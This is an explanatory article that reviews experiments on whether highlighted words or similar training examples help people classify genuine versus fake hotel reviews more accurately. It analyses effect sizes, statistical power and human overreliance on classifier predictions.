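# Do Highlighted Words or Similar Examples Help People Classify Text More Accurately?

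## What do highlights and examples show a reader, and how is their benefit measured?

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or genuine and fake reviews. It learns from training texts that are already labelled correctly. Most classifiers output a label without a reason, so researchers have developed methods to explain each prediction. Two kinds of explanation are common for text. A feature-based explanation marks or scores the parts of the text, usually words, that most influenced the classifier. An example-based explanation shows other texts, usually labelled training texts similar to the one the reader is judging. Researchers hope that people who see either kind of explanation will judge the text better than people who don't.

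*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. It reports that feature-based explanations of text tend to improve human accuracy, the share of texts that people label correctly, while example-based explanations in text classification do not.

There is little evidence for this contrast. The survey cites three studies of highlights. Two of them, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) and *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), share two authors and a task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In the third, *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018), participants played a trivia game with a computer as teammate. The only study of examples that the survey cites is Lai and Tan (2018).

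Retrieved training examples also helped players in the trivia study, which doesn't fit the survey's contrast between highlights and examples. Novices gained most from examples and experts gained most from highlights, but the survey's summary table reverses these results. The survey's statement about highlights covers any text data, while its statement about examples covers only text classification. A trivia game can therefore fall under the first statement but not the second, though this difference in scope makes the contrast weaker than it looks. The table also lists two studies in which feature-based explanations made no significant difference to performance.

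### From word weights to highlights

The simplest classifier in the hotel-review experiments is a linear one that treats each review as a "bag of words": it ignores word order and uses only which words occur and how often. Training gives every word a weight. To label a new review, the classifier multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and takes the label from the sign of the total. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, who built the first version of the hotel-review collection, write the rule as

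label = sign(w · x + b),

where x holds the word counts (which they rescale for length), w the weights and b the constant.

An invented review reads, "My stay in Chicago was lovely and the small bathroom was spotless." Suppose that negative weights point to "deceptive" and positive ones to "genuine", and that the constant is zero. Four words have the following weights, and the rest are negligible: *chicago* −0.9, *my* −0.6, *bathroom* +0.7 and *small* +0.4. The total is −0.9 − 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.4 = −0.4, so the classifier outputs "deceptive".

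The numbers are made up, but their directions match the best classifier that Ott and colleagues trained. In that classifier, "chicago" and "my" were among the strongest signs of a deceptive review, and "bathroom" and "small" were among the strongest signs of a genuine one. Few readers would guess either pattern unaided. Paid writers who had not stayed at the hotels wrote the deceptive reviews, and Ott and colleagues point to other research in which liars had trouble with spatial detail. Lai and colleagues suggest that someone who imagines a stay is more likely to name the city than a specific place in it.

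This table shows several ways to present the same review to a reader. Bold type marks highlighted words, and both the review and its neighbouring reviews are invented.

| Form of help | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Unsigned highlights | **My** stay in **Chicago** was lovely and the **small** **bathroom** was spotless. |
| Signed highlights | **My** (red) stay in **Chicago** (red) was lovely and the **small** (green) **bathroom** (green) was spotless. |
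| Nearest genuine review | The room was small but quiet, and the bathroom was spotless. |
| Nearest deceptive review | My husband loved our stay in Chicago and the view was lovely. |

Unsigned highlights show a reader which words mattered, but not which label each word supports. A reader who sees *Chicago* and *bathroom* highlighted has to work that out alone. Lai and Tan highlighted the ten words in each review with the largest weights, ignoring whether the weights were positive or negative, because the signs would have revealed the classifier's label. One group saw all ten words in the same colour. Another saw a heatmap, in which darker shades marked more heavily weighted words.

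Signed highlights also use colour to show which label a word supports. Lai and colleagues used red for deceptive and green for genuine, again with darker shades for words with more weight. The invented review would have two red words and two green ones, so the reader would have to compare their shades. *Chicago* is the darkest word, and the red words outweigh the green by 1.5 to 1.1. A careful reader can therefore often work out the classifier's label from signed highlights, but can do so from unsigned ones only if they already know what the words indicate. Because the two kinds of highlighting help in rather different ways, a result for one may not hold for the other.

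A linear classifier comes with its word weights ready to display. A neural network does not, since the effect of a word may depend on all the others. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that estimates word weights for any classifier. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability that comes out. It then fits a small linear model that predicts those probabilities from the words still present, using no more than a fixed number of words. The coefficients of this small model are the word weights, and their signs supply the colours. Formally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

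Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z runs over the altered copies, f is the classifier, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original text. If copies without *Chicago* tend to get a lower probability of being deceptive, whatever else is missing from them, *Chicago* receives a weight towards "deceptive".

LIME makes altered copies of a text by choosing at random how many distinct words to remove, then which ones, and deleting every occurrence of each, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024). By default, it makes 5,000 copies. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that for a linear classifier, LIME gives each word a score of approximately its weight times its TF-IDF value, a count that is scaled up for words that are rare in other documents. So for the simplest classifiers, LIME roughly reproduces the existing weights. For complicated ones, it describes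 the classifier's behaviour only near one text, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no faithful linear summary may exist if the behaviour is very irregular even there.

### Neighbours and prototypes

A nearest neighbour is the training text closest to the given text under some numerical measure of similarity. One crude measure is the number of distinct words two texts share. The invented review shares eight words with its deceptive neighbour (*my, stay, in, Chicago, was, lovely, and, the*) and six with its genuine neighbour. Many of these words have nothing to do with deception. Practical systems use better measures, but the reader still sees only the texts and has to decide which similarities matter.

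Lai and Tan showed each participant in their examples group two labelled training reviews, the genuine one and the deceptive one most similar to the review being judged. Like unsigned highlights, these examples do not show what the classifier predicted, and they need not reflect how it works. A linear classifier adds up weights and never compares a review with stored reviews, so a neighbour chosen by overall similarity is related evidence more than an explanation of the prediction. By contrast, Feng and Boyd-Graber's trivia system finds the most relevant training document and gives that document's label as its answer, so the retrieved text is the basis for the prediction.

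Another sort of example is the prototype, which represents a whole class. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prototypes from examples that resemble the current case. A prototype of a deceptive review would be a typical deceptive review, even if it had little in common with the review being classified. Some classifiers also use prototypes to choose a label. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes one for sentences from film reviews, with 40 prototypes for each of the two labels. A neural network turns every sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier gives a new sentence the label of the prototype whose numbers are closest.

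In one of Hase and Bansal's cases, the classifier gave a positive label to a sentence saying that a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two. The closest prototype was a sentence calling another film not great but "a perfectly acceptable widget". The two sentences share almost no words, but both turn from complaint to mild approval. The reader has to notice this similarity, although Hase and Bansal also listed the words that mattered most for the match, "but" and "funny".

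### Comparison groups

Whether any of these displays helps depends on what the researchers compare it with. Lai and Tan used five groups, which cover most of the possibilities. One group got no help, and the others saw an explanation without the predicted label, only the predicted label (the prediction-only condition), the label with an explanation, or the label with a random explanation. For the random explanation, Lai and Tan highlighted as many words as in the real heatmap but picked them by chance.

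| Groups compared | What a difference in accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| No help and explanation alone | People can draw something useful from the explanation itself |
| No help and prediction only | People gain from knowing the classifier's label |
| Explanation alone and prediction only | An explanation cannot fully stand in for the label, or the reverse |
| Prediction only and prediction plus explanation | The explanation adds something to the label |
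| Prediction plus random explanation and prediction plus real explanation | The content of the explanation matters, not just its presence |

The benefit of highlights is measured against showing people the predicted label alone, because the label itself can improve accuracy. In an invented example, people are right 50% of the time without help, 70% with the label, and 72% with the label and highlights. The label and highlights together add 22 percentage points, but only two of those come from adding the highlights.

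The survey's summary table compares explanations with "no explanations", which could mean either baseline. The choice of baseline matters a good deal for examples. In Lai and Tan's experiment, examples alone did not significantly improve accuracy, but accuracy was higher when they accompanied a predicted label.

Rong and colleagues also warn against studies that compare explanation methods only with each other, because such a study always produces a winner, even if none of the methods is better than no explanation. Comparing each method only with the baseline is not enough either. A claim that highlights work better than examples needs a direct comparison between them. If highlights beat the baseline significantly and examples do not, the two gains may still be almost the same size and fall on either side of the significance threshold.

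### Accuracy and its substitutes

The survey's claim is about human accuracy, but many experiments on explanations measure something else. Rong and colleagues sort the outcomes into four groups: trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of people and AI. Accuracy belongs to the last group, and good results in the other three do not imply good accuracy.

Reliance is how often people give the same answer as the classifier. Lai and Tan call it "trust" and can compute it only for groups that see the predicted label. Suppose a classifier labels 17 of 20 reviews correctly, and a participant working alone would label 11 correctly. If she copies every prediction, her reliance is 100% and her accuracy rises from 55% to 85%, though she has used no judgement of her own. She also copies the classifier's three mistakes, which is overreliance. An explanation that only leads people to copy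 the classifier will therefore raise their accuracy whenever the classifier is more accurate than they are.

To do better than copying the classifier, she would have to spot at least one of the three errors without rejecting any correct prediction. With 18 right answers she would reach complementary performance, meaning that the person and classifier together are more accurate than either alone. Chen and colleagues note that many studies have looked for this and not found it. The survey's claim about highlights uses a weaker standard, since people can improve on their unaided accuracy and still do worse than the classifier.

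Simulatability is how well people can predict the classifier's output, rather than the correct label. Hase and Bansal measured it in two ways. In forward simulation, people study a set of predictions with explanations and then predict the classifier's output on new texts. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text with its prediction and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the text. Researchers still use this distinction for large language models, for instance in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). They now also test the explanations that such models write about themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with both people and language models as predictors.

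A person can get better at predicting a classifier's output without getting any better at classifying text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject but happened to appear almost only in the atheism posts. Knowing this helps a person predict the classifier's answers but not recognise an argument for atheism. Hase and Bansal separated the two abilities in their test by choosing equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each label, so that anyone who simply gave the true label would score 50%.

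The results for text were weak. Across five explanation methods, the change in people's ability to predict the classifier's output ranged from a loss of 1.9 percentage points to a gain of 3.8, with margins of error of about nine points or more. The experiment involved only 32 students, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured how well people predict the classifier, not how accurately they classify text themselves, so it is not evidence for or against the survey's claim.

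Finally, stated preference is how people rate an explanation when asked. Hase and Bansal's participants scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". On text, LIME received the highest average rating, 4.8, but it improved simulatability by about one percentage point. Across all methods for text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in correct predictions of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which is consistent with no relation.

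## What did the deceptive-review experiment find?

The survey's statement about examples is based on an experiment that Lai and Tan ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They posted the results in 2018 and presented them at a conference in January 2019, so later papers cite the study as Lai and Tan (2019). Among people who did not see the classifier's label, only highlights improved accuracy significantly, but accuracy was just slightly higher with highlights than with examples.

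### The reviews

The experiment used 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews of 20 hotels in Chicago. Ott and colleagues collected the positive half. To get reviews they knew were fake, they paid 400 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to write one. They asked each worker to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a fake customer review that sounded realistic and made the hotel look good. Workers had up to 30 minutes and took eight on average.

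The genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, where some reviews may be fake. To reduce that risk, Ott and colleagues chose popular hotels, which have less to gain from a few fakes, and dropped reviews by first-time authors. They also removed reviews that had fewer than five stars, were very short or were not in English. That left 2,124 of 6,977 reviews. They drew 400 of these with about the same spread of lengths as the fakes, so that length would not reveal which reviews were fake.

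The negative half came later and has the same structure, with 400 fake complaints from Mechanical Turk and 400 genuine reviews of one or two stars. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), the genuine negative reviews came from six sites, including Expedia and Yelp, though Lai and Tan describe all the genuine reviews as coming from TripAdvisor.

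People are bad at telling deceptive reviews from genuine ones. Ott and colleagues asked three students to judge 160 of the positive reviews, and they got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right. Half the reviews were deceptive, so guessing would give 50%, and only the first student did significantly better than that. All three tended to believe the reviews, and one called fewer than 12% of them deceptive.

### The nine groups

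Lai and Tan trained a linear support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on 80% of the reviews. It labelled 87% of the remaining 320 correctly, and participants judged the same 320. There were nine groups of 80 participants, and each participant judged 20 reviews, so each group made 1,600 judgments, or five per review. Nobody could take part twice, so each person saw only one form of help. Participants earned five cents per review and two more for each correct answer.

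Every participant first guessed the labels of three training reviews and saw the right answer after each guess. The screen showed the same kind of help as in the main task. Participants also had to pass an attention check.

Four groups did not see the classifier's label. The control group saw only the review. The other three saw the review with plain highlights, with a heatmap, or with the nearest genuine and nearest deceptive training reviews. Neither the highlights nor the heatmap showed whether a word counted toward genuine or deceptive. A note told the highlight group that classifiers use the marked words to decide whether a review is genuine, but not which way each word counts.

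The other five groups saw the label. One saw it alone, one with the heatmap, one with the two examples, one with a random heatmap, and one with a sentence saying that the classifier was about 87% accurate. No group saw the label with plain, single-colour highlights.

On one screen from the examples group, the review to judge is a roughly 120-word complaint about a mildewy room and runny eggs at the Omni hotel. Below it are about 500 words of examples, made up of a deceptive complaint about a crowded weekend at another hotel and a cheerful genuine review of a third. The deceptive example opens with the writer and his wife arriving for a stay, much like the review to judge. But the genuine one also mentions "my husband" and "my stepdad", so a reader who suspects that family details signal deception would find them under both labels.

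### Accuracy without the label

The p-values in this table come from comparing each group with the control group. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the help had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Help | Accuracy | Gain over no help (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
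| Two examples | 54.4% | 3.3 | 0.056 |
| Highlights | 55.9% | 4.8 | 0.006 |
| Heatmap | 57.6% | 6.5 | <0.001 |

All of these effects are small. Out of 20 reviews, the average participant got 10.2 right with no help, 10.9 with examples, 11.2 with highlights and 11.5 with the heatmap.

The survey's contrast between highlighting and examples matches these results, since both kinds of highlighting passed the significance threshold and examples narrowly missed it. But each p-value comes from comparing one form of help with no help. When Lai and Tan compared the heatmap directly with examples, its 3.2-point lead was not significant (p = 0.069). They therefore rejected their hypothesis that highlighting would work better than examples, which they had based on examples taking more effort to read. They had also expected the heatmap to beat plain highlights, but that difference was not significant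 either (p = 0.335).

Plain highlights and examples were even closer, differing by 1.5 points (p is about 0.39 in a simple test). Although only one of them was significantly better than no help, there is almost no evidence of a difference between them.

### How large a difference could the experiment detect?

The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between the two forms of help, so a non-significant result does not show that they are equally good.

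Another 80 people would have given a slightly different average, and the standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For the difference between two groups with accuracy near 50% and 1,600 judgments each, it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,600 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,600) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. A difference has to be roughly twice its standard error to be significant, which here means about 3.5 points. The heatmap's lead over examples falls just short of that. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.2 to 6.6 points. At one end of this range the heatmap is no better than examples, and at the other its lead is twice as large as the whole gain from examples.

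If the true lead were 3.2 points, an experiment of this size would detect it less than half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 190 people per group instead of 80.

Even this is optimistic, because the calculation treats all 1,600 judgments as independent. The same assumption reproduces the p-values that Lai and Tan report almost exactly. But each participant made 20 judgments, and some people may be better at the task than others, in which case 20 judgments from one person carry less information than 20 from different people. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

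1 + (20 − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If ρ were only 0.05, the standard error would rise to about 2.5 points, and a difference would have to reach 4.8 points to be significant. The heatmap would still be clearly better than no help. Plain highlights, with their gain of 4.8 points, would be right on the threshold.

A later reanalysis of the raw data also does not clearly separate the three explanations by accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared each group with a procedure in which a person and the classifier judge a review separately and a second person breaks any tie. The procedure was more accurate than people who saw an explanation without the label, by 7.3 to 14.9 points for the heatmap group, 8.7 to 17.0 for the highlight group and 10.1 to 17.9 for the examples group. The examples group did worst here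 too, but the three ranges mostly overlap.

### Accuracy with the label

The label made more difference than any of the explanations. The table gives accuracy and reliance for the five groups that saw it.

| Help besides the label | Accuracy | Reliance | Reliance when the label was right | Reliance when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 64.4% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Random heatmap | 69.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
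| Two examples | 69.7% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Real heatmap | 72.5% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Statement of 87% accuracy | 74.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

The label alone raised accuracy by 10.8 points over no help. Everything Lai and Tan added to the label raised accuracy further, with p-values below 0.001. Examples added another 7.8 points, so this experiment supports the survey's statement about examples only for people who did not see the label.

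It's less clear why the examples helped. The random heatmap contained no useful information, but it raised accuracy by 7.4 points, about 70% of the gain from the real heatmap. People apparently follow a label more readily when it comes with something that looks like a justification. The words in the real heatmap also mattered. Reliance was 78.7% with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one (p < 0.001), and accuracy was 3.2 points higher with the real one. Lai and Tan conclude that people got information from the weights and that the benefit was not only a placebo effect.

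The experiment did not include a similar check for examples, such as a group that saw the label with two randomly chosen reviews. Accuracy with examples was only 0.4 points higher than with random highlighting, so the whole gain from examples could be a placebo effect.

The most effective addition was a sentence about the classifier's accuracy, which explained nothing about the review. In further groups, a false version of that sentence worked nearly as well. When Lai and Tan told people that the classifier was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, people's accuracy was still 70.1%, slightly higher than with examples. It fell to 65.1%, not significantly better than with the label alone, when they spelled out that this meant 5 correct predictions out of 10.

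### Following the classifier or judging it?

The reliance figures show where the gains came from. The classifier was right on 87% of the reviews, and a participant could be correct either by following a right label or by rejecting a wrong one. Accuracy is therefore

0.87 × r + 0.13 × (1 − w),

where r is reliance when the label is right and w is reliance when it is wrong. The real heatmap raised r by 14.3 points and w by 14.1. People gained 12.4 points of accuracy on the reviews that the classifier got right and lost 1.8 on the ones it got wrong, which gives the overall gain of 10.6. With examples, r rose by 10.4 points and w by 9.8.

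Both kinds of explanation made people follow the classifier more often, by almost the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy improved because the classifier was usually right. There is little sign that either explanation helped people notice its mistakes. However, each group made only about 200 judgments on reviews the classifier got wrong, too few to rule out a modest effect.

Lai and Tan are more positive. They conclude that people can tell right labels from wrong ones to some extent, because all five groups relied more on the right ones. But the difference was significant in only two groups, the one shown the accuracy statement and the one shown the random heatmap. Neither the real heatmap nor the examples produced a significant difference, so it is hard to credit explanations with helping people tell the labels apart.

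A participant who copied every label would have reached 87% accuracy, and no group came close to that. Berger and colleagues find that people in this experiment were poor at telling good advice from bad and followed too little advice overall, so accepting more of it would have improved their accuracy.

The exit survey fits this account. Among people who saw the label and heatmap, those who said the hints had influenced them got 77.6% right, compared with 68.9% for the rest. In the two groups that saw highlighting without the label, people who found the hints useful did no better than people who didn't.

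### Is there any evidence that the heatmap beats examples?

The two halves of the experiment together give some evidence that the heatmap helped more than examples. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher with the heatmap than with examples when the label was shown (p ≈ 0.08), and 3.2 points higher when it was hidden. Different people took part in each half, so the two results are independent. Their average is a difference of about 3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.2 and a p-value of about 0.01. The p-value rises to about 0.07 with the same allowance as before for differences between participants.

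A small advantage for the heatmap is therefore more likely than none, but it would be only about three reviews in a hundred. This differs greatly from the survey's account, in which one kind of explanation works and the other does not. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) also reports overlapping ranges for the gains when the label was shown, 7 to 13 points for the heatmap and 4 to 11 for examples. Part of the heatmap's lead in that half of the experiment may come from persuasion, since people relied on the label more with the heatmap than with examples.

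This evidence concerns heatmaps only. Plain highlights had a smaller lead over examples with the label hidden, and nobody saw them with the label.

### What participants learned from the training reviews

Lai and Tan suggest that examples alone helped so little because participants had two more reviews to read each time and because it is difficult to judge how similar two texts are. Completion times are consistent with the first reason. The examples group took 14.4 minutes on average, the longest of the nine groups, while the group shown the label and accuracy statement took 8.3 minutes, the shortest. However, the longer time does not show that the extra effort is why examples helped so little.

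They suspect that the gain from highlights came from the three training reviews and might have disappeared without them. One of these reviews was deceptive and had the word "my" highlighted many times. Participants saw the correct answer after guessing, so they could connect the word with deception and look for it later. One participant described doing this after noticing in training that "the review with the most "My's" and "I's" were deceptive".

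If this is right, training taught participants which label "my" supported, which the unsigned highlights did not show. Participants could then apply the rule to new reviews without further help. For a word that did not appear in training, they could not tell from the highlights which label it supported. Lai and Tan therefore suggest tutorials that teach people what the important words mean, and Lai and others later tested such tutorials.

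Participants are unlikely to have known this rule already. Ott and colleagues cite earlier research in which liars used "I" and "my" less often, supposedly to distance themselves from what they were saying. Writers of the fake hotel reviews used these words more often, perhaps because they had never stayed at the hotel and stressed their own presence to sound credible.

The examples group saw far more labelled reviews, 40 neighbouring ones over the course of the task, and could in principle have worked out the same rule, but nothing on the screen directed them to the word "my". One participant's comment isn't enough to show whether this explains the difference. An experiment could test it by giving the training reviews to one highlight group and not to another, but Lai and Tan gave them to everyone.

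### Limits of the task

The classifier was right on 87% of the reviews, while unaided people were right on 51%. Lai and Tan acknowledge that results from a task with such a large gap may not carry over to other tasks. For instance, when people and the classifier are about equally accurate, following the classifier more often doesn't make people more accurate unless they can tell when it is right.

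Lai and Tan note that most people have read online reviews and may have formed false beliefs about how to spot a fake. Highlighting unexpected words could therefore help more here than in a task where readers already know what to look for, such as deciding whether a review is favourable.

People also wrote the deceptive reviews to order, so some of the patterns that the classifier learned may reflect the assignment more than deception. For example, Ott and colleagues note that the positive fakes contained more positive emotion words than the genuine reviews, although researchers often associate lying with negative emotion. One would expect this from writers told to praise the hotel. A participant who learned from the highlights that "my" and "Chicago" are signs of deception would have learned something true of this collection, but not necessarily of the fakes that hotels and their competitors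 post.

In some cases, no classifier or reader could tell from the text alone whether a review is deceptive. Lai and Tan point out that someone could copy a genuine review word for word and post it as their own, which would make it deceptive.

The highlights came from a linear classifier, and Lai and Tan expect people would find explanations of more complicated classifiers harder to interpret. They also caution that Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the wider population, though they consider them a better guide than machine learning experts to how ordinary people use such help.

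## What do readers need before they can use highlighted words?

Readers need to know which label each word supports. Lai and Tan's highlights didn't show this, and the small gain in accuracy seen with them may have come from three practice reviews. In 2020, Lai and colleagues ran three follow-up experiments on the same hotel reviews, each with 480 people from Mechanical Turk. A short tutorial raised accuracy by about five percentage points, and colouring the words by label raised it by another ten. But readers can also work out the classifier's answer from the colours without thinking about the words, so much of the second gain may come from copying that answer.

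### Emulating people and discovering patterns

To explain why highlights helped so little in earlier studies, Lai and colleagues distinguish two ways of using machine learning. In the emulating mode, people supply the correct labels and the model learns to reproduce their judgment, as in recognising objects in photographs. In the discovering mode, the labels come from events in the world, such as whether a defendant released on bail commits a crime, or whether the writer of a hotel review stayed there. A model can then find patterns that people don't know about, and it may be more accurate than they are.

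Highlights have a different purpose in each mode. People need little help to recognise a dog, but highlights can show a developer that the model is using the wrong part of the picture. In the discovering mode, highlights are meant to teach people something new, but people have little prior knowledge to help interpret them.

Emulating and discovering are two ends of a scale, and what a model learns by emulating experts may still be new to a novice. Detecting deceptive reviews is close to the discovering end, and deciding whether a review is favourable is close to the emulating end.

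### What a tutorial teaches

In the first experiment, everyone judged 20 reviews without help, but five of the six groups did a tutorial first. One tutorial was a list of six rules from research on deceptive reviews. For example, deceptive reviews tend to mention things outside the hotel, using words like "husband" or "vacation", while genuine ones describe the space more specifically, using words like "small" and "bathroom".

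Three other tutorials used ten training reviews. Participants guessed each review's label, then saw the correct label, the classifier's label, and the ten most important words, coloured red for deceptive or green for genuine. Lai and colleagues chose the reviews at random for one tutorial. For the second, they used SP-LIME, which tries to cover as many important words as possible. For the third, they used spaced repetition, which favours important words that come up again at least three reviews later. The last tutorial combined the rules with the spaced-repetition reviews.

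The published paper shows the results as bars. Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, gives the exact figures.

| Tutorial | Accuracy afterwards | Share who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Six rules | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Ten random reviews | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| Ten reviews chosen by SP-LIME | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Ten reviews chosen for spaced repetition | 57.9% | 65.0% |
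| Spaced repetition and rules | 59.2% | 90.0% |

Only the rules (p = 0.018) and the random reviews (p = 0.007) were significantly better than no tutorial. These p-values account for the 15 possible comparisons among six groups, which makes them stricter than those in the 2019 experiment. No two tutorials differed significantly. Lai and colleagues had predicted that reviews would teach more than rules, that carefully chosen reviews would teach more than random ones, and that the combination would work best. The results supported none of these predictions. People's ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy, since the random reviews had the lowest rating and the highest accuracy.

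The random reviews helped, but these participants studied them before the task instead of during it, and saw them with highlights and the classifier's answer. The result therefore doesn't show that example-based explanations work as Lai and Tan tested them.

Interviews suggest why the tutorials didn't teach more. Before the main experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering graduate students think aloud as they went through the tutorials. All 12 who saw training reviews were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine. Seven of them resorted to memorising words, and one recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Students who had the rules used a couple of them, but some complained that there were too many to remember.

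### Unsigned and signed highlights

If memory was the obstacle, help during the task might remove it. In the second experiment, all six groups took the tutorial with rules and spaced repetition, then judged 20 reviews with different amounts of help.

| Help during the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% |
| Signed highlights and predicted label | 72.3% |
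| The same, plus the rules | 70.5% |
| The same, plus the rules and a statement of the classifier's accuracy | 74.0% |

Lai and colleagues tested signed and unsigned highlights, both of which marked the ten most heavily weighted words and used darker shades for larger weights. The only difference was that signed highlights also used colour to show which label a word supported. Accuracy was slightly lower with unsigned highlights than with no help, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.67). Signed highlights raised accuracy by 10.3 points over no help and by 12.9 over unsigned highlights (p < 0.001 for both).

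The tutorial had already shown everyone which class many words pointed to. If people had remembered enough of these words, unsigned highlights should have helped by showing them where to use that knowledge. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people reached 57.6% accuracy with an unsigned heatmap after only three practice reviews, almost the same as the 57.8% in this experiment after a much longer tutorial. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it doesn't suggest that more training makes unsigned highlights more useful.

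Adding the predicted label to signed highlights brought no further significant gain. Lai and colleagues conclude that signed highlights are enough to improve performance and leave people with more control over the decision than a displayed label would. Whether people keep that control depends on how they use the colours.

### Counting colours

In one tutorial review, the writer thanks a hotel for a wonderful stay in Chicago. Seven of the review's ten highlighted words are red (*ask, back, be, chicago, i, my* and *will*) and three are green (*on, that* and *very*). A reader can see that there are more red words than green and answer "deceptive" without reading the review. That is the classifier's prediction, and in this case it is correct.

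Counting the red and green words does not always reveal the prediction, because four dark green words can outweigh six pale red ones. Readers can correct for this by also comparing the shades. Some uncertainty remains because of the constant and the unmarked words, which matter most when the red and green totals are close.

Signed highlights therefore come close to disclosing the label. The people who saw them may have read the reviews better, or they may have worked out the classifier's answer and copied it. Their overall accuracy can't separate these explanations. Suppose someone gave the classifier's answer on a random 78.5% of reviews and the opposite answer on the rest. The classifier in this experiment was right on 86.3% of reviews, so this person's accuracy would be

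0.863 × 0.785 + 0.137 × 0.215 ≈ 0.707,

the same as that of the group with signed highlights.

Reviews that the classifier got wrong are a better test, because copying the classifier makes people less accurate on those reviews and better reading should not. Lai separates correct from wrong predictions only for the groups that also saw the predicted label. People who saw signed highlights and the label followed 77.5% of the correct predictions and 61.1% of the wrong ones, so they were right on only 38.9% of the reviews that the classifier got wrong.

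Trained people without help were right on 60.4% of reviews overall. If their accuracy was about the same whether or not the classifier was right, then showing the label and highlights together raised accuracy by 17 points on the reviews the classifier got right and lowered it by more than 20 points on the others, as copying would. However, people who saw the label could copy it directly, so those who saw only the coloured highlights may have behaved differently.

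Lai and colleagues point out that people followed correct predictions significantly more often than wrong ones. Anyone who does better than chance without the classifier's help would do the same. A person who is right 60% of the time, whether or not the classifier is right, agrees with 60% of its correct predictions and 40% of its wrong ones. That 20-point gap is larger than the 16 points observed.

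The tutorial may also have encouraged people to trust the colours. The classifier was right on all ten reviews in each set, so participants never saw it make a mistake. But people with signed highlights spent about as long on the 20 reviews (6.9 minutes) as people without help (7.0 minutes). If most of them had only counted colours, they would probably have been faster.

A little evidence suggests that some people did better than they would have by copying the classifier. In the four groups with signed highlights, 26 of 320 participants (8.1%) beat the classifier on the 20 reviews they judged, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues take this as a reason to hope for complementary performance. But with only 20 reviews, a participant who followed correct and wrong predictions at the average rates above would beat the classifier by luck about 5% of the time.

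### A more accurate classifier with less useful highlights

If people simply copied the label that the colours revealed, highlights from a better classifier should help them more. The third experiment compared the linear classifier with BERT, a neural language model that classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly. Lai and colleagues took BERT's highlights from LIME, which gives signed weights, and from attention values, which BERT uses internally to weight each word's contribution. Attention values are never negative, so they give only unsigned highlights.

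Half the participants first studied ten reviews chosen by spaced repetition for the classifier and type of highlight they would see. Nobody saw the predicted label during the task.

| Highlights | Signed? | Accuracy without tutorial | Accuracy with tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier's weights | Yes | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| LIME weights for BERT | Yes | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT's attention values | No | 54.1% | 58.2% |

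The tutorial helped overall, and the three kinds of highlights all differed significantly from one another (p < 0.001). Attention highlights came last, but they mark different words from LIME and also leave out each word's direction, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of direction as the second experiment does.

The comparison between the linear classifier and LIME is more informative because both kinds of highlights were signed. People did five to eight points better with the linear classifier's highlights, even though LIME was explaining BERT, which was more accurate, so the gap can't come from people copying a more accurate model. The linear classifier's words may have been easier to learn. Lai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a classifier drew its important words from a narrower set, and the tutorial helped more with the linear classifier's highlights (8.7 points)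 than with LIME's (5.7).

Another possibility is that LIME's colours are a less reliable guide to the prediction. Hase and Bansal describe a classifier that gave a positive label to the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." LIME listed five words, all with weights smaller than 0.04, while the constant in its small linear model was 0.91. Almost all of the prediction came from the constant, which can't be shown in colour because it isn't attached to any word. A reader who counted the coloured words would learn very little about the classifier's answer.

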